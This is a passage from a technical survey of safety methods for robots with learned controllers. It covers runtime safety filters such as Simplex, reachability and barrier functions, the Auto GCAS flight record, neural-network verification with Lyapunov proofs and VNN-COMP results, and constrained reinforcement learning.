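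Early Simplex designs assumed nearly linear dynamics. Engineers chose a linear backup controller and found a Lyapunov function for it, which gave them an ellipsoidal recoverable set. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) writes this set as xᵀPx < 1, where x is the state and P is a matrix that fixes the ellipsoid's shape. Checking a state takes a few multiplications, but the ellipsoid can leave out many other recoverable states. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes later work that made Simplex less conservative by using reachability analysis, which computes the states a system can reach.

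**Hamilton-Jacobi reachability** computes the largest recoverable set that any controller could achieve. Engineers first choose a function l(x) that measures the margin to harm in state x, such as the distance to a person, with negative values for a collision. They divide the possible states into a grid and start with V(x) = l(x) at each point. Then they repeatedly apply the update

V(x) ← min{ l(x), maxᵤ min_d V(x′) }

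where u is the machine's command, d is a disturbance such as a gust or a person who speeds up, and x′ is the state one time step later. Each round looks one step further into the future. Once the values stop changing, V(x) is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it chooses the best commands and the disturbances are the worst that the model allows. States with V(x) ≥ 0 are recoverable, and the calculation also yields the best command in each of them, so it supplies a backup controller as well. The method takes its name from the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, the continuous-time version of the update.

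This method needs a model of the full dynamics and bounds on the disturbances, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the warehouse robot's two variables, gap and speed, need 10,000 points, and six variables need a trillion. A legged robot with twelve joints has 24 variables from the joint angles and speeds alone, so it would need 10⁴⁸ points. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports similarly rapid growth, along with high approximation error, in methods that replace the continuous dynamics with a finite set of symbolic states. Engineers can still use the grid for a simplified model with few variables, but they have to show that the real machine follows that model closely enough.

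**Control barrier functions** replace the grid with a formula. Engineers look for a function h(x) that is zero or positive on the states they want the machine to stay in. The filter then only allows commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the set, h may fall fairly quickly. As h approaches zero the permitted rate of fall also shrinks to zero, so the machine can approach the boundary but not cross it. Among the allowed commands, the filter picks the one nearest to the learned controller's. When the command enters the dynamics linearly, as motor torques usually do, this is a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem with one unknown per actuator. The solution changes smoothly, so the machine avoids the jerks that come from switching between two controllers.

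For the warehouse robot, h can be the actual gap minus d(v). Full braking makes this h rise by 0.6 m per second at any speed, so at least one command is always allowed while the robot is moving. The choice of α determines when the filter intervenes. With α(h) = h, a robot cruising at 1.5 m/s has to start slowing when the person is 4.9 m away. With α(h) = 5h, it can wait until 2.4 m, but then it has to brake more sharply.

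The program usually takes little computation to solve. Finding h is the hard part, because at every state in the set some command within the actuators' limits must satisfy the inequality. Hobbs and colleagues explain that software can search for such functions automatically when the dynamics are polynomial, though this takes moderate to heavy computation. They also say that methods for finding these sets generally don't scale to complex machines with many variables. The inequality must also depend on the command. It wouldn't if h measured only the gap, because the motors change the robot's acceleration and affect the gap only later. Extensions of the method handle such delays.

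Some barrier functions do steer a machine back towards safety, contrary to the objection in TR 5469. According to Hobbs and colleagues, if the barrier function h is concave, the filter brings the machine back across the boundary into the safe region whenever an allowed command exists.

**Predictive filters** test each learned command by simulation instead of describing the recoverable set in advance. In each period, the filter simulates what would happen if the machine carried out the learned command once and then followed the backup controller. It accepts the command only if the simulated path stays admissible and ends in a small set of states that engineers know to be safe indefinitely, so the machine always has a safe plan. These states can be a standstill in a safe place for a ground vehicle, a circling pattern for a fixed-wing aircraft, or an orbit that stays at a safe distance for a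 spacecraft.

One forward simulation takes far less computation than a grid, and the amount grows much more slowly with the number of variables. The method also adapts easily when the surroundings change, because the next simulation can use the new information. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies this idea to autonomous vehicles. The software computes the full set of positions that the vehicle and each opponent could reach over a short horizon, and switches to a collision-avoiding controller if the vehicle's set overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's set. Hobbs and colleagues describe a more demanding spacecraft simulation in which an optimiser searches for a backup path at each step, while the craft must stay at least 0.5 km from another.

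Prediction depends heavily on an accurate model, and errors tend to grow with the length of the simulated path. Designers can shorten the path by finding a larger set of known safe states beforehand, but this brings back some of the work that prediction was meant to avoid. A simulation also checks only certain moments, so a fast machine could in principle leave the admissible states between checks unless designers add a margin.

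| Method | What engineers must supply | How cost grows with the number of state variables | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Full dynamics and bounds on disturbances | Exponentially, mostly before operation | Impractical beyond a few variables |
| Control barrier function | Dynamics, actuator limits and a valid h | Slowly in operation, steeply when searching for h | No valid h, or one that covers too few states |
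| Predictive filter | Accurate dynamics, a backup controller and a small safe set | Moderately for a simulation, faster for an optimiser | Errors in long predictions |

### Leaving the backup controller unverified too

In the original Simplex, engineers verify the backup controller before the machine goes into use. This limits them to simple backups, which usually have small recoverable sets. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this verification, so even the backup can be a neural network.

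The machine starts with a stored plan that ends in a safe state. In each period, the learned controller proposes a command and the backup proposes a sequence of commands to follow it. A checker simulates the combination. If the result is safe, the machine carries out the learned command and stores the backup's sequence as its new plan. Otherwise, it discards both proposals and takes the next step of its stored plan. A bad proposal from the backup can therefore make the machine stop unnecessarily but cannot make it unsafe.

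Mehmood and colleagues prove that the architecture is safe and report two case studies. In one, an optimising controller coordinates several robots. In the other, neural network controllers provably prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the controllers occasionally output unsafe commands.

With this approach, the safety proof depends on the checker and its model. If wind or sensor error makes the path uncertain, the checker has to simulate every path that the uncertainty allows. Hobbs and colleagues describe two schools of thought, one that heavily verifies the backup and the monitor, and one that assumes nothing about the backup. The second seems more promising for robots with learned controllers, because a learned backup can find escape routes that a simple braking rule would miss.

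### The flight record

The best-known supervisor in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16s in 2014. In this case the untrusted controller is the pilot. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery, and compares it with a digital terrain map plus a buffer. If the path meets the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

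Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him three times over the radio to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The case supports this approach's central claim, because the system worked without any model of what the pilot would do.

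It worked under favourable conditions, though. The ground does not move and had already been mapped, and engineers know the dynamics of an F-16 very well. They may know a kitchen robot's dynamics well too, but the things around it move and have not been mapped in advance.

Hobbs and colleagues also mention that Auto GCAS is 98 percent reliable, and that knowing this increased test pilots' trust in it. If the figure means that the system fails one time in fifty when it is needed, the system is still valuable to pilots, who seldom need it. But a learned controller that needed such a system once an hour would experience a failure roughly every two days. Partly for this reason, Hobbs and colleagues see runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety, not as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

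A supervisor can also cause harm by acting at the wrong time. The requirements for Auto GCAS forbid a recovery during aerial refuelling or landing, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, the system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so separate monitors check the hardware and software for such failures. A machine with several supervisors needs rules for conflicts between them. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary, a system that deals with the ground first may let the aircraft cross the boundary. A combined supervisor could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more to develop.

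Learned agents have since flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, under runtime assurance. Safety pilots were on board, so these flights are weaker evidence of how a supervisor performs when nobody can step in. Certification has also begun to catch up, with ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishing a standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. The first edition followed the Simplex design, and the second allowed other kinds of filter.

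### Guardrails for robots that follow instructions

Robots that take spoken instructions can do harm without violating any physical limit. A filter that prevents collisions won't stop a robot from putting a soft toy on a hot stove. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that such robots need a layered version of the supervisor. (Foundation models are the large pre-trained networks that developers adapt into VLA models and planners.) According to the paper, the layers must protect the physical safety of each action, the good sense of each decision in its context, and people's ability to predict and trust the robot.

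In this architecture, a monitoring layer assesses risk from the robot's perception, plans and commands. A decision gate screens each plan before the robot begins, and can reject it or ask the user what was meant. An action gate checks every command on its way to the motors and changes any that would break a physical limit. The guardrail should share no parameters or training objectives with the model it monitors, and as little training data as possible, so the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

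The main alternative is to train the model itself to behave safely. Kim and colleagues accept that this improves typical behaviour, but object that if the model fails in a situation unlike its training data, nothing stops its output from reaching the motors. They add that real-world datasets rarely include catastrophic failures, the cases that matter most. This is a strong argument for an action gate but a weaker one for the rest of the architecture, because judging whether a plan makes sense may itself take a foundation model, which is neither small nor verified. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models from different developers can share training data and fail together. They also acknowledge that a large model may respond too slowly, so the action gate has to apply cautious limits until the decision gate finishes.

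The architecture also protects end-to-end VLA models less than robots with a separate planner. These models give the decision gate no plan to screen, so the action gate becomes the main safeguard. The action gate can keep the arm away from a vase, but it has limited ability to detect that the robot has misinterpreted which cup to pick up.

Two other recent papers also support supervision during operation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses Simplex for this, because testing and verification before deployment cannot guarantee that a machine will encounter only behaviour its designers anticipated. The supervisor intervenes at thresholds taken from the tests and enforces constraints taken from verification. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, calls for hardware safeguards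 as well as runtime assurance to block unsafe commands.

### Do filters make robots too cautious?

Many roboticists object that a filter built for the worst case makes a robot useless. A robot that stops whenever someone might step in front of it will hardly move in a busy corridor. Excess caution can also reduce safety, because people switch off systems that annoy them. In a study of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single unnecessary pull-up.

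The designers of Auto GCAS took this seriously enough to rank preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers concluded that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to begin a recovery in time. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the system would rarely interrupt one. Pilots can also choose a setting with smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the system off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the order of the requirements was critical to the system's acceptance.

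Some of the caution comes from crude design, and better filters remove it. A filter that picks the nearest safe command can slow a robot slightly where a simple switch would brake hard. Predictive filters can often use a larger recoverable set than an ellipsoid worked out in advance. Kim and colleagues point out that caution can also come from several safety layers each adding its own worst-case margin. They suggest "conservatism allocation", in which the decision gate rejects a plan only when the action gate can't enforce the necessary margins.

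Their example is a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot while it still held the pan. Under their scheme, the monitoring layer turns the danger into a keep-out zone around the child, with a radius of 1.0 m instead of the usual 0.3 m. The robot slows down, takes another route and puts the pan down further away. This is an illustration, not a trial, and it depends on the monitoring layer recognising both the child and the heat.

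The rest of the caution comes from the machine and its surroundings. With brakes twice as strong, the warehouse robot could stop from full speed in 1.2 m instead of 1.8 m. Halving its reaction time instead would reduce the distance to about 1.5 m. Removing the filter would leave the stopping distance unchanged and let the robot enter states from which it cannot stop in time.

Uncertainty about people is harder to reduce. *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots* (Strawn and Sokol, 2023) notes that a robot often doesn't know the intentions of the people around it. The 1.8 m figure assumes that nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s. For someone running at 3 m/s, the robot would need almost 2.8 m. A manufacturer can get more work out of the robot by assuming that people walk rather than run, but the filter's guarantee holds only for people who are no faster than assumed.

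## Prove the learned controller safe

Simplex keeps a machine safe whatever its learned controller does. Researchers in neural-network verification and certified control aim instead to prove how the controller itself will behave. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function made of multiplications, additions and a few simple nonlinear steps. Without anyone having to interpret the network's weights, a verification tool can bound its outputs over a whole set of inputs, including infinitely many that would never be tested.

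*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the tool's task as showing that a network's output Φ(x) lies outside a set of unsafe outputs S for every x in a set of inputs X. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call such guarantees "essential for certification and reliability" in robotics and other safety-critical fields. Collins Aerospace, which supplied one of the competition's test problems, needs them because aviation authorities want evidence that a network has no unintended functions.

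A proof would be especially useful for a balancing robot, because its learned controller may have no simple backup. It could also provide the known method that TR 5469 requires for a network to count as class II.

### Lyapunov stability

Suppose the state x of a machine changes according to dx/dt = f(x), where f combines the plant and its controller. The desired state is x = 0, and f(0) = 0. This state is stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting within δ of zero stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start close enough to zero also converge to it.

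The definition covers infinitely many trajectories, and engineers can seldom solve the equations for even one. Lyapunov's method avoids solving them. It needs a function V(x) that satisfies two conditions in some region around zero:

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else.
- dV/dt = ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 everywhere except at zero.

V then falls along every trajectory. If the set of states with V(x) ≤ c is bounded and lies inside the region, no trajectory that starts in the set can leave it, and every such trajectory converges to zero. The set is therefore part of the region of attraction, which *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) defines as all the starting states from which the system is guaranteed to converge.

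A machine with a single state variable shows how this works. Let dx/dt = x + u, where u is the command. Without control, any deviation grows exponentially. The controller pushes back twice as hard as the deviation, up to the actuator's limit of 2:

u = −2·clip(x, −1, 1)

where clip limits x to the range from −1 to 1. This is a small neural network. The most common nonlinear step in such networks is the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and

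clip(x, −1, 1) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1

so two ReLU neurons are enough. With V = x²/2, the chain rule gives dV/dt = x·dx/dt.

| State | Command u | dx/dt | dV/dt |
|---|---|---|---|
| x between −1 and 1 | −2x | −x | −x², negative except at zero |
| x between 1 and 2 | −2 | x − 2 | x(x − 2), negative |
| x above 2 | −2 | x − 2 | x(x − 2), positive |

Negative states mirror the positive ones, so V falls from every starting state with |x| below 2, and x settles at zero. If x starts at exactly 2, the push and the drift cancel, and the machine stays there. If x starts at 2.01, its distance from 2 grows as 0.01eᵗ, so x reaches about 3.5 after five time units.

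The proof's guarantee holds only inside the region it gives. A larger network would not extend that region, because the actuator cannot push harder than 2.

### Training a controller together with its proof

In the example V was easy to guess. For a drone it isn't, so researchers train a second network to serve as V. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. The researchers choose a region and a starting guess for both networks.
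2. Training adjusts the networks to reduce violations of the two Lyapunov conditions at a sample of states.
3. A verifier searches the whole region for a state that still violates a condition.
4. If it finds one, that state joins the training sample and the loop returns to step 2. If an exhaustive search finds none, the conditions hold throughout the region.

Chang, Roohi and Gao popularised this loop in 2019 with *Neural Lyapunov Control*. The loop finishes only if some controller can stabilise the machine throughout the region. If the designers of the one-variable machine asked for a proof from −3 to 3, the verifier might return x = 2.5 as a counterexample, since dV/dt = 1.25 there. More training couldn't fix this, so they would have to shrink the region.

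Much recent work seeks a good certified region and a good starting point for training. According to *Two-Stage Learning*, earlier methods could usually only refine a controller and Lyapunov function that already worked, so they depended on carefully tuned starting points. Its first stage produces a pair that almost works, and the second refines it. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses network structures that automatically make the Lyapunov function V positive, which leaves fewer conditions to verify. It then enlarges the certified region step by step without retraining. Extending the method to systems with more state variables is future work.

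A certified region can also be smaller than the region where the controller works. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) proves that a neural controller stabilises a levitated iron ball, a system with three state variables. V decreases over a larger set of states than the proof covers, because the proof can only use a set of the form V(x) ≤ c that fits inside the chosen region. This error is on the safe side, but a manufacturer relying on the proof would have to keep the machine out of states it could handle.

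### Checking every state

The verifier in step 3 must rule out violations at infinitely many states. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes several kinds of tools for this, including constraint solving, abstract interpretation (which bounds all possible outputs at once), optimisation and reachability.

**Constraint solving** uses the fact that a ReLU neuron is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. Once every neuron's setting is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can check whether any input leads to an unsafe output. But a network of 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of settings, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. Reluplex (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids listing them all. It first finds a solution that may break the on-off rule at some neurons, then repairs those neurons, and splits the problem into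 cases only when repairs fail.

Its test case was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to prevent aircraft collisions. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. One property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools in the 2026 competition solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. In 47 of these problems the property was false, and the tools produced a flight situation that violates it.

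The underlying problem remains hard despite faster tools. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* cites Katz and colleagues for a proof that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Similarly, *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) proves that verifying Lyapunov functions built from ReLU networks is co-NP-complete. A violating state is quick to check once found, but proving that none exists may take exponentially long. Their tool lists the regions where the network is linear and checks many of them at a time until all are covered, much as the table above does for the one-variable machine.

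**Bound propagation** gives up some precision to gain speed. The tool passes a whole range of inputs through the network and computes a range guaranteed to contain every output. Suppose it has to show that dx/dt in the example is negative for all x from 0.3 to 1. The command u then lies between −2 and −0.6. Adding the two ranges puts dx/dt between −1.7 and 0.4, which is inconclusive. The true range is −1 to −0.3. The estimate is loose because it combines the largest x with the weakest command, which occurs only at the smallest x.

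Tools deal with this in two ways. They can split the range and try again, a method called branch and bound. The upper bound on dx/dt is −0.05 for x from 0.3 to 0.55 and −0.1 for x from 0.55 to 1, so two pieces complete the proof. Tools can also track how quantities depend on each other, for example with a zonotope. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as the set of points reached from a centre by moving along fixed directions, each scaled by a number ε between −1 and 1. Here x = 0.65 + 0.35ε and u = −1.3 − 0.7ε, so dx/dt = −0.65 − 0.35ε, which gives the exact range in one step.

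These methods have trouble at x = 0, the state that matters most. With plain ranges, a piece from a to b passes only if b is less than 2a, so no finite number of pieces reaches zero. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that, similarly, earlier certificates that allow a small numerical tolerance cannot certify asymptotic stability near the target. The iron-ball study handles this area separately by checking that the linearised system is stable there.

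**Closed-loop reachability** extends these bounds from one command to a whole motion. The ACAS Xu properties cover only single advisories, and a sequence of reasonable advisories could still end in a collision. A reachability tool starts with a set of states, bounds the commands the network could issue from them, and computes a set that contains every state the plant could reach one step later. It repeats this for each step and checks that no set contains an unsafe state. The proof covers only the steps computed, whereas a Lyapunov proof has no time limit.

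The bounds get looser with each step. If the example starts between 0.5 and 1 and takes a step of 0.1, the true set shrinks to 0.45–0.9, but plain ranges give 0.35–1.0, which is wider than the starting set. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests a more precise tool, CLIPPER, on 12 problems from ARCH-COMP, a competition for verifying dynamic systems. CLIPPER solved an airplane model with 12 state variables and an attitude-control problem with six, among the largest in the collection. CORA, an established tool, left both undecided. Another tool, immrax, solved both but took four to six times as long.

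### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

VNN-COMP tests verification tools every year on networks and properties that researchers and companies submit. A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main track. It won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94 percent) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The main track grew from 16 sets of problems to 24 between the two years, so the difference in totals does not measure progress.

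The table gives α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on seven of those sets.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
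| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Network size is a poor guide to difficulty. The VGG-16 problems only involve checking whether slightly changing the pixels of one photograph can change its label. An indoor-robot set, on which the tool solved 99 of 100 problems, covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. The safety certificates are more relevant to robots because each proof has to cover the entire bounded state space. The networks involved have at most a few thousand parameters, and half of the 12 certificates were false. On the drone problems, only two of the 13 tools produced any proofs.

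The 94 percent also doesn't measure how likely a tool is to verify a manufacturer's own network, because contributors choose the problems and time limits. They sometimes remove easy cases to make a set harder, or shrink a network so that tools can handle it. The vision transformers, for example, have only two or three layers. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, but the contributors had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore not expose a tool that claims false proofs.

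### A proof about the wrong machine

Control engineers object that every proof, like a run-time safety filter, depends on the accuracy of its plant model. Suppose the real machine in the example drifts 20 percent faster than the model, so that dx/dt = 1.2x + u. The push and the drift now cancel at x = 2/1.2, or about 1.67. A state that starts at 1.8 therefore diverges, even though the original proof covers it.

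Verifiers can prove the property for a range of models. If the drift coefficient may be anything up to 1.2, the same function V still proves the property for every starting value below 1.67. The proven region is smaller, but the designers no longer need the exact coefficient. Someone still has to justify the range, and contact with a soft or slippery object is much harder to bound than the drag on an aircraft.

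Some proofs also simplify the physics to suit the tools. In the drone problems in VNN-COMP, a small trained network replaces the equations of motion because the network contains no trigonometric functions. Those proofs therefore apply to a drone that moves as the network predicts. Yarbrough and colleagues avoid this substitution by certifying the exact smooth equations.

*Closing the Loop* replaces continuous motion with discrete steps, following the competition's guidelines, and warns that this changes the closed-loop behaviour. The discrete model can be stable when the real machine is not. Suppose the controller in the example updates its command every 1.5 time units. Under the usual approximation, which multiplies the current rate of change by the step length, each step turns a small deviation x into −0.5x, so deviations die out. In the real machine, with the command held constant between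 updates, each step turns x into (2 − e¹·⁵)x, or about −2.5x, so small deviations grow.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but a robot's processor rounds every result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the processor adds the 1 first, and 1 if it subtracts first. So two processors that add numbers in different orders can compute different outputs from the same weights and inputs.

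In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input violated a property on one computer but not on another. They scored the results first with no tolerance and then with a tolerance of one millionth, which raised the number of wrong answers attributed to the verifier CORA from 2 to 20.

For 2026 the organisers let a counterexample earn full points even if it misses the output condition by up to 10⁻⁴, but such a counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. This rule seems to have affected the results for a set of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs, and two other tools got credit for 17 counterexamples each. Since 34 proofs and 17 counterexamples add up to 51, at least one problem counts as both proved and refuted.

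Developers can deal with rounding error in several ways. The tool PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes general software verifiers that researchers have applied to networks, and methods for networks with quantised (low-precision) weights. Developers can also prove a stricter property than they need, such as a gap of 0.51 m when 0.50 m is enough, so that a rounding error of 10⁻⁴ no longer matters. This seems sufficient for most physical limits, but it works less well for stability near the target, where the margin shrinks to zero.

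The verifier may also contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, on a set that contributors had built around well-hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months. Ladner and colleagues name a more robust solution as a long-term goal, in which each tool outputs a proof that others can check. An assessor could then trust a small proof checker instead of a large, frequently changing verifier.

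### "The image contains a person"

A proof requires a precisely stated property, and nobody can write one for perception. The National Academies committee describes how a network learns the label "pedestrian" from images that people have labelled. No formula over pixel values separates images with a person from images without one, so a verification tool has nothing to check the network against.

Verifiers usually prove robustness instead. They take a hand-labelled image and show that no small change to its pixels alters the network's answer. This needs no definition of a person, but it covers only images very close to those already collected. Even this weaker property is hard to obtain. One 2026 problem set included image classifiers trained specifically so that their robustness could be proved. The best of them was both correct and provably robust on 66 percent of its test images, for pixel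 changes of up to 2/255 of the full range. For changes of up to 8/255, the best figure was 35 percent.

The taxiing problems use a more ambitious method. A generative network produces the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two variables that represent changes in the surroundings. The generator and controller together form a single network with these four inputs, and the tool can check the commands for every combination of inputs within stated limits. The proof then covers every image the generator can produce, but it doesn't cover a runway with a parked truck on it, for example, if the generator never produces one.

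Designers can also leave perception out and prove only that the controller is safe if its position estimates are accurate to within, say, 10 cm. They then need other evidence that the estimates are that accurate. None of these methods helps with hazards that depend on what an object is, such as a blanket on a heater.

### How far this is from a vision-language-action model

VLA models commonly have billions of parameters, and one with three billion would be 750,000 times as large as the largest network covered by the safety certificates. Size is probably not the main obstacle, since tools have handled VGG-16, but VLA models also rely on transformers, which are hard to verify. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 62 percent of problems on transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies bounds for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million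 parameters, but only on the attention step of individual early layers and for five text samples at a time. It proves nothing about the whole model's output.

The spoken instruction also makes safety harder to prove. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a claim about all inputs is tractable only if a compact rule describes the set of inputs. If the set is every text up to a certain length, a tool that can only query the model may have to try them all. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word instructions. A manufacturer could restrict users to a short list of commands, but that would remove much of the reason for using a VLA model.

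Proof is more realistic for the small networks that may run beneath such a model, for example one that keeps the robot upright while the VLA model decides where to go. These networks take a few measurements as inputs, and engineers can state what they must do. But a legged robot with twelve joints has 24 or more state variables, at least twice as many as the airplane model in *Closing the Loop*, and its feet keep making and breaking contact with the ground.

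## Train the controller to be safe

Neither a collision filter nor a proof of stability would stop a robot from mixing bleach with ammonia while cleaning a kitchen. Many researchers in robot learning therefore want the controller itself to learn what to avoid. They think a supervisor added afterwards comes too late and has too little information, so developers should build safety into the training data, the objective and the model.

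In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) call it a misconception that developers can build a capable robot first and make it safe afterwards. They are most concerned about hazards that depend on context, such as handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old or cutting a building's power outside scheduled maintenance. Nobody can list rules against all such hazards in advance, and few of these rules follow from the positions of objects. An external guard would need about as broad an understanding as the robot it monitors, which they describe as an open challenge.

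Decisions at every stage of a robot's life affect its safety. Developers mostly collect successful expert demonstrations, so the training data contain few failures or recoveries. Adding more is difficult because recording dangerous situations may put people at risk. The architecture determines what the robot remembers. A robot that has loosened a jar's lid, for example, must remember this so that it doesn't later pick the jar up by the lid. Hardware sets limits that training can't remove, so a robot without an odor sensor can't smell that milk has spoiled before serving it.

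Developers face a dilemma in training because they want to make a model with broad skills safe at particular tasks without eroding those skills. Much of the safety of language models comes from post-training, the further training that follows the initial run on huge datasets. Robotics has done much less post-training. Sinha and colleagues object only to relying on guardrails alone, since their own stages include guardrails during operation. Their paper is a research agenda without experiments, so the evidence has to come from studies of particular training methods.

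### Constrained reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers can discourage harm only by subtracting a penalty from the reward, and they have to guess how large to make it. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the two apart. The robot earns a reward r for progress on the task and incurs a cost c for each safety violation. Training then looks for the controller that solves

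maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

where E is the average over many runs of the task, t counts the time steps and d is the limit on cost. The factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps less weight.

The usual way to enforce the limit is a multiplier λ, which acts as an adjustable price on cost. Write R for the average reward and C for the average cost. Training improves the controller's score on R − λC, then updates the price:

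λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

where α sets the size of each adjustment. The price rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls when there is room to spare.

Suppose a delivery robot only has to choose its speed v. It earns a reward of 4v per run and commits v² violations on average, and the limit is one violation per run. For a given λ, the best speed is 2/λ. Starting from λ = 1 with α = 0.1, training goes as follows.

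| Round | Price λ | Best speed | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 1.39 | 1.94 |
| After many rounds | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A developer using a fixed penalty would have had to guess that the right penalty was 2. With a penalty of 1, the robot would drive twice as fast and commit four violations per run, while with a penalty of 4 it would drive only half as fast as it could have.

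The robot breaks the limit in all the early rounds, which is one reason developers train in simulation. *SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the simulator with a learned world model, a network that predicts the video and the safety costs that would follow from the robot's actions. The robot can make its mistakes in the predicted video. Sinha and colleagues see promise in such models but warn that they are poor at predicting events missing from their training data, which include most rare accidents.

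### What a limit on average cost permits

Two robots can count as equally safe under a limit on average cost even if only one of them injures people. For example, one household robot might scuff the furniture in one run out of ten, at a cost of 1 each time. Another might behave perfectly in 9,999 runs out of 10,000 and severely injure someone in the remaining one, at a cost of 1,000. Both average 0.1 per run, so both would meet a limit of 0.1. If 10,000 copies of the second robot each did ten runs a day, they would severely injure about ten people daily.

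The constraint is weaker still if every violation has a cost of 1, whatever its severity. The second robot's average cost is then 0.0001, and a robot that caused a severe injury in one run out of ten would still meet the limit.

Developers can instead limit the average cost of the worst 1 percent of runs. That average is 1 for the first robot and 10 for the second, so a limit of 2 would reject only the second. But the controller can learn from the injury only if it happens during training. An accident with a one in 10,000 chance per run has a 90 percent chance of never happening in 1,000 simulated runs.

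Discounting can also give too little weight to harm that comes late. With the common choice of γ = 0.99, harm 500 steps into a run counts for less than 1 percent as much as the same harm at the start. Discounting therefore suits collisions better than semantic hazards, where the harm may come long after the mistake.

### SafeVLA

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied constrained reinforcement learning to a VLA model in simulated homes. The robot had to find an object somewhere in several rooms, pick up an object in front of it, or do both to fetch an object. The researchers drew on 150,000 indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 digital objects.

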